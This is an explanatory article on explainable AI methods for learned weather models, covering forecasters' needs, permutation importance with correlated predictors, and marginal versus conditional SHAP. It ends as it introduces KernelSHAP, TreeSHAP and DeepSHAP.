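# Explainable AI for learned weather models and its usefulness to forecasters

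## What forecasters see and what an explanation is meant to add

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods for finding out how a machine-learned model produces its output. Researchers apply these methods to learned weather models, which forecast a storm hazard or the whole atmosphere using a rule fitted to past data. A physics-based model solves equations for how the motion, heat and moisture of the air change over time, and its developers know what each term stands for. A learned model may contain millions of fitted numbers, none of which has a meteorological meaning on its own.

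Forecasters call the models and tools they consult "guidance". *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to any predictive model or tool that helps a forecaster decide what to issue. Learned guidance predates the current wave of AI. *Making the Black Box More Transparent* (McGovern, Lagerquist and colleagues, 2019) traces linear regression in meteorology to at least the 1950s and machine-learned forecasts of thunderstorm hazards to the mid-1990s. The paper starts from forecasters' complaint that such models are "black boxes".

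### Three kinds of learned weather model

A storm-hazard model takes a table of predictors, with one row per storm, and returns probabilities. The main American example is ProbSevere, which NOAA (the US weather and ocean agency) developed with CIMSS, a satellite-meteorology institute at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its software tracks each storm in radar and satellite imagery, computes the storm's attributes, and adds data on the surrounding air. Gradient-boosted decision trees then turn this row of numbers into probabilities. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions such as "is the dewpoint at least 60°F?", and boosting fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. CIMSS's *ProbSevere Quick Guide* (2025) lists four probabilities for the next hour: hail at least an inch across, gusts of at least 58 miles per hour, a tornado, or any of these. National Weather Service forecasters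 have used ProbSevere widely since 2016, according to the abstract of *ProbSevere version 3*. Version 3 became operational in August 2025.

Image networks work on maps instead of tables. Most are convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters over a grid and combine the patterns they pick out. The tornado network that McGovern and colleagues describe represents each storm as a grid of 32 by 32 points, 1.5 km apart, with twelve radar variables at every point. From these roughly 12,000 values and a vertical profile of the nearby atmosphere, it estimates the probability that the storm will produce a tornado within the hour. LightningCast similarly uses satellite images to predict lightning, and CIMSS announced that NOAA would put its first version into operation later in 2025.

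Global forecast models have the largest input and output. They start from an analysis, a best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and compute the same fields a few hours later. They then take their own output as the next input. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reports that its model, AIFS, runs four times a day in six-hour steps out to 15 days, on a grid of about a quarter of a degree. AIFS has been operational since 25 February 2025, and ECMWF has since added an operational set of 51 slightly different forecasts. The US counterpart, AIGFS, was upgraded on 27 July 2026, according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026).

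Physics-based models are still in use. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, a comparison of global models from eleven institutions, point out that learned models produce only some of the fields a weather service needs and make tropical cyclones too weak. The US Storm Prediction Center now has learned models for tornadoes, wind, hail and wildfires in service, but its staff report problems that they say may have slowed forecasters' uptake of them (Harrison, Jirak and Marsh, 2026, *Lessons Learned from the Development and Implementation of AI Forecast Guidance*).

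The size of a model's input limits the form an explanation can take. If the inputs are storm attributes, a person can read a ranked list of them. For an image network, a heatmap over the radar image is the natural form. The AIFS grid has roughly 540,000 points, each with many variables, and the output is just as large, so a user must first choose one quantity to explain, such as wind speed over the Bay of Biscay in three days.

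### Four distinctions

Some models need no separate explanation. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites a scheme by Horinouchi and colleagues for predicting whether a tropical cyclone will intensify rapidly. The scheme counts how many of twelve predictors lie within favourable ranges, so anyone can see what each one contributed. ProbSevere is not readable in this way. Each of its trees is a simple flowchart, but a person would have to follow the storm through every tree and add up the results. For such models, researchers use a post hoc explanation, which is an approximate account of the model's behaviour produced by a separate method after training. The account can be wrong even when the model works well. Many authors call the readable models "interpretable" and the others "explainable", but usage varies.

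A local explanation deals with one forecast, such as a 70% chance of hail for one storm at one moment. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many cases. McGovern and colleagues trained a random forest, another ensemble of decision trees, to tell rain, freezing rain, snow and ice pellets apart. Over the whole dataset, its skill depended most on the surface wet-bulb temperature, the temperature air reaches when water evaporates into it. This global finding is sensible, but on a night when surface temperatures are far below freezing everywhere, the choice between snow and ice pellets may well depend on a warm layer higher up, and a forecaster who relied on the global ranking would look at the wrong predictor.

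Sensitivity is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Attribution is the share of the output that a method credits to an input, relative to a reference input called the baseline. Suppose a model's tornado probability climbs from 5% for a storm without rotation to 95% for a strongly rotating one, then levels off. For a storm far out on the level part, slightly more or less rotation changes nothing, so the sensitivity to rotation is zero. Yet rotation accounts for 90 percentage points of the forecast if the baseline is an otherwise identical storm with no rotation, and for none if the baseline is another violently rotating storm. Readers of heatmaps easily confuse sensitivity with attribution, and McGovern and colleagues warn that the places where a small change would move the probability most are not necessarily the places that mattered most for the original prediction.

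The last distinction is between faithfulness, how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility, how reasonable it looks to an expert. A heatmap for a tornado forecast might highlight the hook echo, the curl of rain around a rotating updraft that severe-weather forecasters learn to look for. That map is plausible, but it is faithful only if the network's probability depends on the hook. Higgs and colleagues caution that an explanation can match a scientist's prior understanding and still misrepresent how the model reached its output.

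An explanation can also look implausible and still be faithful to the model. In work by Tian and colleagues, the sensitivities of GraphCast, a learned global model, were numerically exact but physically odd, with a response to moisture about ten times too strong. The fault lay in the model, and an expert who rejected implausible explanations would have missed it.

### What people want explanations for

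McGovern and colleagues gave an early account of the uses of explanations in meteorology. They argued that explanations help developers find bugs and check that a model uses physically relevant inputs. Once the model is in use, explanations help forecasters trust it and learn where it works and where it falls short. If a model overtakes human forecasters, they might learn from its explanations, which might also suggest new scientific hypotheses. Higgs and colleagues add another group of users, the people who evaluate and compare models. Each group needs a different result from a successful explanation.

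| Who asks | Typical question | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the model rely on a flaw in the data or an artefact of training? | Someone finds a fault and repairs it |
| Evaluator | Why do two models with similar scores behave differently? | The explanation separates models that the scores cannot |
| Scientist | Has the model picked up a relationship nobody had noticed? | Physics or independent data confirm it |
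| Forecaster | Should I believe this forecast, for this storm? | The issued forecast or warning is better |

An explanation that is useful to a model evaluator is not necessarily useful to a scientist. In the winter-precipitation experiment, McGovern and colleagues trained both a random forest and a support-vector machine, a quite different algorithm, for the same task. The two performed about equally well, yet their most important predictors were mostly different, even though the team had already removed strongly correlated predictors. Both rankings may describe their models correctly, so an evaluator can learn from them. But a scientist who wants to know what controls freezing rain has two conflicting answers, and the models' scores give no reason to prefer either.

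Developers and forecasters need explanations that differ mostly in scope. Higgs and colleagues contrast a developer, who may care whether a model has learned consistent sensitivities across many weather regimes, with a forecaster, who may need to know what drives one unusual prediction. A developer can spend weeks on a suspicious pattern that appears in a thousand cases, but knowing about the pattern does not tell a forecaster whether tonight's storm is one of those cases.

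The assumption that advocates most often take for granted is that trust leads to better forecasts. CIMSS lists both greater forecaster confidence and longer warning lead time among ProbSevere's applications, and the two are easy to conflate. Confidence is useful when the guidance is right, but an explanation that made forecasters equally confident in right and wrong guidance would lead to overreliance, where they accept model output that is wrong. Only experiments with forecasters can detect this.

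### Who asks for them

Much of the institutional demand for explanation comes from specialists in forecast verification. In *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) drew on a June 2024 workshop at the University of Reading that brought together verification researchers, operational forecasting centres and AI developers. They argue that designers build physical balances into a conventional model, so a missing balance is a sure sign of an error in design or code, whereas in a learned model the same balance is "at best an acquired trait". Even after checking the balance in many cases, evaluators have less assurance about the next one, particularly if the storm is unusual. They cite Storm Ciarán, which struck the UK and Europe in November 2023, when learned models generally got the track right but missed the strength of the winds. They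 therefore want standard benchmarks to include explanation tools that probe whether a model gets the right answer for the right reason.

Bröcker and colleagues also write that explainability "will be required by law". They support this with recital 27 of the EU's AI Act, which describes transparency as including "appropriate traceability and explainability". This support is weaker than the claim, because a recital explains the thinking behind a law and does not by itself impose duties. The paper also does not list what an operational weather model would have to explain. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues later cite the same paper when they write that regulatory requirements are starting to appear, so their statement is not independent evidence. Bröcker and colleagues concede that methods for meeting such demands are not well developed, and they worry that learned models may face a stricter standard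 than physics-based ones did.

Demand for explainable AI is modest when nobody requires it. ECMWF's *Unlocking the black box* summarises a literature review and survey in which 25.5% of geoscience papers mentioned AI and 6.1% mentioned explainable AI. In natural hazards and surveying, people prioritised explainability only when paying users or funders required it.

Forecasters ask for information about learned models, but often for something other than the explanations XAI provides. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports Korean user studies in which practitioners wanted to know how the model performs in different rainfall scenarios, how it reasons, and how confident it is. Only the request to know how it reasons is for an explanation in the XAI sense. Cains and colleagues had 16 US forecasters rate twenty attributes of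 guidance before interviewing them. At least half called it essential to know the failure modes and the verification record, and to be able to compare the guidance with observations. Fewer than half called the item on input rankings and attribution heatmaps essential, either for training or for operational use. The sample was small, but it consisted of the heatmaps' intended users.

### Guidance under time pressure, and the later scoring

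A forecaster on a severe-weather shift has minutes to decide on a warning, with radar, satellite images, surface observations and the output of many models to look at. The forecasters whom Cains and colleagues interviewed are selective about what they use. They compare guidance with observations, look at how it has changed over time, and check it against similar products. They also mentally correct for known biases, and one spoke of a mental library of which model does better in which situation. They like web pages that gather many parameters in one place. One forecaster wanted to use preseason training, not the day of a severe event, to learn how the probabilities are produced. An explanation shown during the event has to be more useful than another look at the radar.

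The standard account of a good forecast in meteorology comes from Allan Murphy, a specialist in verification. He proposed in 1993 that a forecast should be consistent with the forecaster's own judgement, agree with what then happens, and benefit those who act on it. *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part I* (2022) relates the problem with opaque models to the first criterion, because forecasters struggle to reconcile output they cannot follow with what they already know. Explanations address that criterion most directly, while verification addresses the second.

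Warnings are verified by counting hits, misses and false alarms. If ten tornadoes occur, and forecasters warn of eight of them but also issue twelve warnings for tornadoes that don't occur, the probability of detection is 8/10 and the false alarm ratio is 12/20. Probabilities must also be reliable, which means that about 70% of the storms a model gives a 70% chance of hail should produce it. For global models, centres compare the forecast fields with observations and later analyses. The National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026) announced public web pages that show these comparisons for its learned models.

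A single score can mislead. In the comparison by McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, the Chinese learned model achieved the smallest errors in mid-level temperature after day seven by smoothing away details it could not predict. Researchers can still use the same scores to test whether forecasters who have the guidance and its explanation detect more events, or raise fewer false alarms, than forecasters who have the guidance alone.

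## Ranking predictors by shuffling them

Permutation importance is one of the oldest and most popular ways of explaining a learned model. It is a global explanation that ranks predictors by how much skill the model loses when one predictor's values are shuffled among the cases. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, but it works for any model because it needs only inputs and outputs.

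### The procedure

To rank the predictors in a trained hail model, analysts start with a table of test storms in which each column is one predictor. They run the model on the table and compute its score. Then they shuffle one column, such as wind shear, among the storms, so that each storm keeps its own radar attributes but gets another storm's shear. They run the model again without retraining it and compute the new score. The loss of skill is the importance of shear. They then restore the column and repeat the process for the next predictor. Because the result depends on the random order, analysts usually shuffle each column several times and average the results.

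For a score that measures error, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give a formula that amounts to

$$I_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(y_n, f(\tilde{x}_n)\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(y_n, f(x_n)\big)$$

where *N* is the number of cases, *yₙ* is what happened in case *n*, *f* is the trained model and *L* is the error of one forecast. The tilde marks the case after predictor *j* has another case's value. If a higher score is better, the subtraction runs the other way.

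Shuffling a column preserves its average and spread but breaks its link to the outcome, as intended. It also breaks the column's link to the other columns, which causes most of the method's problems. For image networks, McGovern and colleagues shuffle whole maps instead of single values. Each map stays intact, but the temperature field of 1 January 1970 may be paired with the humidity field of 5 April 2012.

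The choice of score matters a great deal for rare events. Suppose 10 storms in 1,000 produce a tornado and the model's probability never reaches 50%. If the analyst converts the probabilities to yes-or-no forecasts at that threshold, every forecast is "no" and the error rate is 1%. Shuffling any column will most likely leave the error rate at 1%, so every predictor gets an importance of zero, even if the probabilities separated tornadic storms from the rest well.

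Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, tested permutation importance on simulated data in which the rarer class made up from 50% to 1% of cases. As that class became rarer, importance based on the error rate gradually stopped separating useful predictors from noise. Importance based on the AUC separated them better. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen event a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event, so it needs no threshold and gives both classes equal weight.

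McGovern and colleagues used the AUC for their tornado network. For their severe-storm models in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 2*, Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022) preferred a score that combines the fraction of events detected with the fraction of "yes" forecasts that come true. This score does not count the many quiet storms that any model gets right.

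### How a duplicated predictor loses its rank

To see how correlation affects the ranking, let x₁ and x₂ be two nearly identical measures of instability, the energy available to rising air, and let x₃ be wind shear, independent of both. Each has a variance of 1, and the model 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.6x₃ has zero error before any shuffling.

Shuffling x₁ gives each storm another storm's value. The difference between two unrelated values has a variance of 2, and the model multiplies the difference by 0.5, so the mean squared error rises by 0.5² × 2 = 0.5. Shuffling x₂ raises the error by the same amount, and shuffling shear raises it by 0.6² × 2 = 0.72, so shear ranks first. But if the analyst shuffles x₁ and x₂ together, so that each storm gets both values from one other storm, the two coefficients act as a single coefficient of 1.0 and the error rises by 2.0. Instability therefore matters almost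 three times as much as shear, even though shear ranks first when each predictor is shuffled separately.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove the general rule for linear models fitted by least squares: the expected importance is twice the squared coefficient times the variance. Because the coefficient is squared, splitting it among near-copies of a predictor sharply lowers the score of each. If a developer supplied five near-copies of instability, each with a variance of 1, and the fit gave each a coefficient of 0.2, each would score only 0.08, though the five shuffled together would still score 2.0. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) likewise reports that the importance of a correlated predictor depends on the size of its group. Tables of storm attributes are prone to this problem. The one that Flora and colleagues used had 113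 columns, many of them different summaries of the same storm property.

Something similar may have happened in *Machine-learned cloud classes from satellite data for process-oriented climate model evaluation* (2022), which describes the importance of surface temperature as unexpected. Every other predictor had a correlation of at least 0.69 with another predictor. The study suggests that surface temperature may have ranked relatively higher because it had no such strong correlate.

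### Multi-pass versions and their direction

McGovern and colleagues call the basic procedure "single-pass" and compare it with a multi-pass version, which they credit to a 2015 paper by Valliappa Lakshmanan and colleagues. In the multi-pass version, the analyst finds the most important predictor, leaves it shuffled, and then shuffles each of the others in turn to see which now reduces the model's skill the most. This continues until every predictor is ranked. The idea is that if one of two duplicate predictors is left shuffled, the model can no longer rely on it when the other is shuffled too.

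In the example, the multi-pass method shuffles shear first, which raises the error by 0.72. It then shuffles one of the instability measures, which adds 0.5. Shuffling the other instability measure adds 1.0, because its errors now add to those of the first. The rise from 0.5 to 1.0 suggests that the two measures are duplicates, but shear still ranks first.

The analyst can also start with all three predictors shuffled independently and restore them one at a time. Restoring x₁ first lowers the error by 1.0, from 2.22 to 1.22, whereas restoring shear first instead lowers it by only 0.72. The ranking is now x₁, then shear, then the other instability measure. The names for the two directions are easy to mix up. *Permutation Importance*, a documentation page for the scikit-explain software package, uses "backward" for starting with nothing shuffled and "forward" for starting with everything shuffled.

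Both rankings are correct for the same model. Working backward measures how much skill the model loses when one predictor is shuffled and the rest are intact, so a predictor with a duplicate scores low because the model can still use the duplicate. Working forward measures how much skill one predictor adds when all the others are shuffled, so having a duplicate doesn't lower its score.

*A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part I* sensibly recommends using single-pass and multi-pass rankings together. However, agreement on the top predictor means little if the multi-pass ranking is backward, because its first step is the single-pass test. The tutorial also describes a forward version that restores predictors in their single-pass order. In the example, that order would put shear first again, so comparing forward rankings from two studies depends on knowing how each study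 chose its order.

In the tornado network of McGovern and colleagues, relative humidity ranked second in the single-pass test but seventh in the multi-pass test, after the north–south wind had taken first place. The correlation between humidity and this wind was only 0.11, too weak for one to simply duplicate the other. McGovern and colleagues suggest that the two may be more strongly related in a small part of the data that has a large effect on the AUC. If so, a table of correlations would not have revealed the relationship.

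Flora and colleagues found a more extreme case in their hail model. The maximum radar reflectivity between 3 and 5 km tied for first in the median of nine rankings, yet the forward methods put it among the worst predictors. The model, a logistic regression, had learned that higher reflectivity at that level makes hail less likely. This is physically backwards, but it offset the contributions of correlated predictors such as updraft speed. Shuffling reflectivity alone removes that offset and leaves the other contributions too large. The forward methods rank reflectivity low because they test it when the other predictors are already shuffled and there is nothing for it to correct.

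### Shuffling predictors in groups

The most direct remedy for duplicates is to shuffle them together, as in the step that gave 2.0 for instability. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) defines a group's score in the same way as a single predictor's, except that all columns in the group are shuffled in the same random order. This preserves relationships within the group and breaks only those between the group and everything else. The paper also defines a score for what a group contributes on its own, with everything outside it shuffled. In the example, shuffling the two instability measures together makes both directions agree on 2.0 for instability and 0.72 for shear, because the groups are independent of each other.

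The term "multi-pass" does not always mean the same thing. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) uses it for shuffling a set of predictors together, which most authors would call grouped permutation.

Shuffling predictors in groups takes little computation, and it suits forecasters, who tend to think in terms of instability, shear and moisture. However, a group's score does not show which of its members matters. Someone also has to choose the groups, either from physical knowledge or from correlations in the data. This is fairly easy for a table of storm attributes but harder on a grid, where every point resembles its neighbours and there are no natural boundaries. *The Influence of Feature Aggregation for Explainable AI for High Dimensional Geoscience Applications* tried several groupings on FogNet, a model that predicts coastal fog, and found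 that the choice can greatly change the explanation. Correlations between groups also remain a problem, since instability and moisture, for example, are not independent however they are grouped.

### Inputs the atmosphere does not produce

The example favors the method because a linear model with the right coefficients is right everywhere, even for a storm with high x₁ and low x₂, which never occurs. A flexible model isn't guaranteed to be right about cases unlike its training data. If an analyst shuffles dewpoint separately from temperature, some cases will have an air temperature of 5°C and a dewpoint of 22°C. The training data contained nothing like this, so the model's output for these cases is more or less arbitrary, but it is still used to calculate the importance score.

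Hooker and Mentch show how this happens using simulated data in which only one predictor affected the outcome, but a second predictor had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Random forests trained on 200 such points roughly followed the true relationship where there were data. In the empty corners, where one predictor is high and the other low, each tree predicted an average from one end of the data or the other, so the forest's output also varied with the second predictor. Shuffling moves many cases into those corners, which makes the second predictor appear to matter.

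In a larger test with ten predictors, five had the same true coefficient, and two of these five were correlated. With random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a predictor whose coefficient was 20% larger. The two faults can therefore have opposite effects on a predictor's score, because sharing a coefficient with a duplicate lowers it, while unrealistic inputs tend to raise it. A reader can't correct a published ranking by assuming that correlated predictors are always ranked too low or always too high.

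*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that, in the linear case, a useless predictor that is correlated with other predictors can keep a non-zero importance no matter how large the test set is.

The size of the error depends heavily on the model. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted several models to a dataset of Boston house prices. In a linear regression with interaction terms, shuffling a zoning variable raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices was 84, so the model with shuffled inputs did far worse than guessing the average price every time. When the team restricted the shuffling to realistic combinations, the increase fell to about 0.7. The restriction made much less difference for a random forest on the same data. They found similar extrapolation in SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the predictors.

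### Shuffling only among similar cases

Conditional permutation avoids most unrealistic inputs by shuffling a predictor only among cases with similar values of related predictors. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) proposed it in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, and Debeer and Strobl (2020) describe the steps in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*. To test x₁, the analyst first selects the predictors clearly associated with it. The split points that each tree uses for those predictors divide the cases into cells. The analyst then shuffles x₁ only within each cell, so a storm with high x₂ gets its x₁ from another storm with high x₂.

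Borgonovo and colleagues use a variant that works for any model. They first convert each predictor to a bell-shaped scale, to keep the new values within the observed range. They then predict x₁ from the other predictors, shuffle only the prediction errors among the cases, and add them back to the predictions. They prove that the new cases have the same distribution as the real ones if the converted predictors follow a multivariate normal distribution. Weather data may well break this condition, for example when two predictors are strongly linked in one weather regime and weakly in others, as McGovern and colleagues suspected for humidity and wind.

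Both approaches change what the score measures. A conditional score is the *unique* contribution of a predictor, given all the others. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.95, only about 10% of the variance of x₁ remains once x₂ is known, and the importance of x₁ falls from 0.5 to about 0.05. The same happens to x₂, so both instability measures look nearly irrelevant, although instability remains the main influence on the forecast. In the ten-predictor test, where Borgonovo and colleagues could calculate the true conditional values, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 cut the importance of each member of the pair from 0.167 to 0.033.

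Restricted shuffling also requires the analyst to model how each predictor depends on the rest, and the choice of method can matter more than the data. For the zoning variable, another restricted scheme that Borgonovo and colleagues tested gave an importance of 54 instead of 0.7. With the cell method, conditioning on too many predictors makes the cells so small that hardly any values can be shuffled. Debeer and Strobl treat the threshold for including other predictors in the conditioning as a setting that moves a predictor's score between its overall association with the outcome and its unique contribution.

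### What the model uses and what carries information

Much of the disagreement about these scores comes from asking two different questions: which predictors this particular model uses, and which predictors carry information about the weather. In the example, the model 1.0x₁ + 0.6x₃ would make practically the same forecasts as the original, but x₁ would now score 2.0 and x₂ would score 0, even though the atmosphere is the same.

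To study the weather, the analyst has to fit new models. One way is to remove a predictor, refit the model and measure the increase in error. Another is to fit a model with that predictor alone and see how much it improves on always forecasting the average. These are the results for the example:

| Measure | x₁ or x₂ singly | Shear | x₁ and x₂ together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 0.5 | 0.72 | 2.0 |
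| Shuffle among similar cases | near 0 | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| Remove and refit | near 0 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Use alone | 1.0 | 0.36 | 1.0 |

Refitting halves the value for shear because a refitted model makes its predictions without shear, whereas a model with shuffled input uses wrong shear values. For single instability measures, the last two rows give opposite results, and both are correct because each measure is highly informative by itself but adds little to the other. Debeer and Strobl compare this with choosing a medical test. If there is money for only one test, the best choice is the one that is most informative by itself, but if an established test is already in use, it is the one that adds most to that test.

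McGovern and colleagues did not report results from repeatedly removing predictors and refitting the model for a task with hundreds of predictors, because it would have taken hundreds of hours. They consider the method infeasible for most deep networks.

In one radar study, shuffling the variables and testing them one at a time gave different top predictors. Berkseth, Lakshmanan and colleagues, in *Determining Which Polarimetric Variables Are Important for Weather/Non-Weather Discrimination Using Statistical Methods*, examined a neural network that separates echoes of rain and hail from those of birds, insects and the ground. Shuffling the reflectivity at 3 km reduced the network's skill the most. When the team tested each variable separately, without the network, the correlation coefficient was clearly the best. It measures how well the horizontal and vertical echoes agree, and is lower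 for irregular objects such as insects. The team ran the shuffling only once, so the exact order is uncertain, but the difference makes sense because a variable can separate the two classes very well by itself and still be replaceable when sixteen others are available.

The 3–5 km reflectivity ranked high in the hail model of Flora and colleagues, but after they removed it along with many other predictors and retrained, the model performed about as well as before. The predictor ranked high because the original model needed it to offset other predictors, so a scientist who took the rank as evidence of what causes hail would have been misled.

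## Dividing a prediction among predictors with Shapley values

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a family of methods for explaining single forecasts, such as a 70% chance of hail from one storm. Permutation importance cannot explain a single forecast because it describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. SHAP divides the difference between the forecast and the model's average output among the predictors. If the average chance of hail is 10%, there are 60 percentage points to divide. SHAP might assign 40 to instability, 25 to wind shear and −5 to a layer of dry air.

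*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. The method uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among cooperating players, with the predictors as the players.

### What the Shapley value averages

Imagine that an analyst reveals a storm's predictors one at a time. After each one, the analyst works out the model's expected output given the values revealed so far, and credits the change to the latest predictor. The credit depends on the order, because the second of two similar predictors changes little once the first is known. A predictor's Shapley value is its credit averaged over all possible orders:

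$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *M* is the number of predictors, *S* is a set of predictors that does not include *j*, |*S*| is the size of that set, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the predictors in *S* are known. The bracketed term is the credit for revealing *j* after the predictors in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the predictors in *S* come before *j*. With three predictors there are six orders, and *j* comes first in two, second in two and last in two. The weight is therefore 1/3 when *S* is empty, 1/3 when *S* contains both other predictors, and 1/6 for each *S* that contains just one of them.

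Lundberg and Lee justify the rule by three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the credits and the average output add up to the forecast.
- **Missingness:** a predictor marked as absent from the input gets no credit.
- **Consistency:** if a developer changes the model so that a predictor adds at least as much as before to every set of the others, its credit does not fall.

An older method for decision trees has the first two properties but lacks consistency because, according to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), it does not average over all orders of the predictors. Its credits depend on the order in which the tree splits on them.

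*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that only Shapley values have all three properties. However, the proof assumes that the analyst has already chosen *v*, which requires deciding what the model would output with some predictors unknown. There is more than one reasonable way to decide this.

### Two ways to leave a predictor out

Most trained models cannot run when a predictor is missing. Training a separate model for every subset of 20 predictors would require more than a million models. SHAP instead uses the one trained model, repeatedly fills in the missing predictors with plausible values, and averages the outputs.

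Marginal SHAP fills in the missing values from randomly chosen storms, whatever the known values are, so it mixes storms much as shuffling does. Conditional SHAP draws the missing values from those that are realistic given the known ones. If the known temperature is 5°C, marginal SHAP may fill in a dewpoint of 22°C, but conditional SHAP will not. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, then approximated it with the marginal one by assuming that the predictors are independent, so the name now covers both.

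The difference matters most when predictors duplicate each other. Let x₁ and x₂ again be two measures of instability and x₃ wind shear, but suppose that x₁ and x₂ are exactly equal in every storm. All three have a mean of zero, and shear is independent of instability. The storm to explain has x₁ = x₂ = 2 and x₃ = 1. Consider two models:

- Model A: 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.6x₃
- Model B: x₁ + 0.6x₃

Both give 2.6 for this storm and agree on every other real storm. Shear gets a credit of 0.6 in every version, which leaves 2.0 for instability. The table shows how much of that 2.0 the expected output contains, depending on which instability measures are known.

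| Known | Marginal, model A | Marginal, model B | Conditional, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The third row shows the source of the dispute. Model B uses only x₁. When only x₂ is known, marginal SHAP fills in x₁ with values from random storms, which average 0, while conditional SHAP fills in x₁ = 2 because x₁ always equals x₂.

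Each predictor's credit is its average contribution over the two orders. Marginal SHAP credits x₁ and x₂ with 1 each in model A, and with 2 and 0 in model B. In conditional SHAP, whichever predictor comes first gets 2 and the other gets 0, so each averages 1 in both models. Conditional SHAP therefore credits x₂ with 1 in model B, even though that model ignores x₂. This does not violate missingness, which concerns predictors absent from the input rather than those the model never uses.

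The predictors do not have to be exact duplicates. If x₁ and x₂ had equal variances, a bell-shaped joint distribution and a correlation of 0.9, conditional SHAP would assign 1.1 to x₁ and 0.9 to x₂ in model B.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal SHAP with an example like this one. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, in the narrow sense that changing an input changes the output. To measure one input's effect, an analyst should set it and let the others vary as they normally do, which gives the marginal average. The conditional average changes the other inputs along with it, so it mixes their effects with the one being measured.

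Suppose a faulty sensor reports x₂ as 0 while x₁ is still 2. Model A's output falls from 2.6 to 1.6, while model B's stays at 2.6. The marginal credits for x₂, 1 in model A and 0 in model B, match these changes. The conditional credit of 1 is wrong for model B, and a developer who relied on it would look for an effect on model B's output when there is none.

The argument for conditional SHAP is that models A and B give the same output for every real storm. Marginal SHAP distinguishes them only by their outputs for storms with unequal x₁ and x₂, which do not exist. As with shuffling, a flexible model's output for such inputs may be arbitrary. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that a model can match the true function on all realistic inputs and still get very different marginal credits from it. The paper cites work in which researchers took models that relied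 entirely on a sensitive characteristic, such as race, and changed their outputs only for unrealistic inputs. The marginal credit for that characteristic disappeared, although the models still relied on it for real people.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, add a statistical argument. They want *v*(*S*) to be the best estimate of the forecast given only the predictors in *S*. The conditional average is best in the sense that it has the smallest expected squared error.

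Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they tested one case for each side. In the first, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default. They then replaced each applicant's values with the average, one predictor at a time, in the order SHAP ranked them. The predicted risk fell much faster under the marginal ranking. However, the test was bound to favour the marginal ranking, because replacing one value with its average in a linear model changes the output by exactly the marginal credit.

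The other test used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and an artificial drug response that depended on 40 of them. The team first fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than ranking by marginal SHAP, because it also gave credit to ignored genes that were correlated with the chosen ones. When the team switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, marginal SHAP spread the credit too. A scientist can therefore get some of the benefit of conditional SHAP by choosing such a model.

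Chen and colleagues also found that crediting predictors a model does not use can be helpful. They trained a mortality model without body mass index, and conditional SHAP still credited the index because it correlates with predictors the model did use, such as waist circumference. An auditor could use this to detect a model that depends indirectly on information its developers deliberately left out.

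A recent review, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), likewise assigns marginal SHAP to debugging and conditional SHAP to measuring predictive importance in the observed data. It calls the definition of *v* often the most consequential choice in this kind of attribution. If a weather study reports "SHAP values" without specifying marginal or conditional, readers can't tell whether a large credit for dewpoint means that the model uses dewpoint or only that dewpoint is correlated with something the model uses.

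### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating *v* for every set of predictors, and the number of sets doubles with each added predictor. Aas and colleagues consider this intractable with more than about ten predictors. The three common algorithms avoid the full calculation in different ways.

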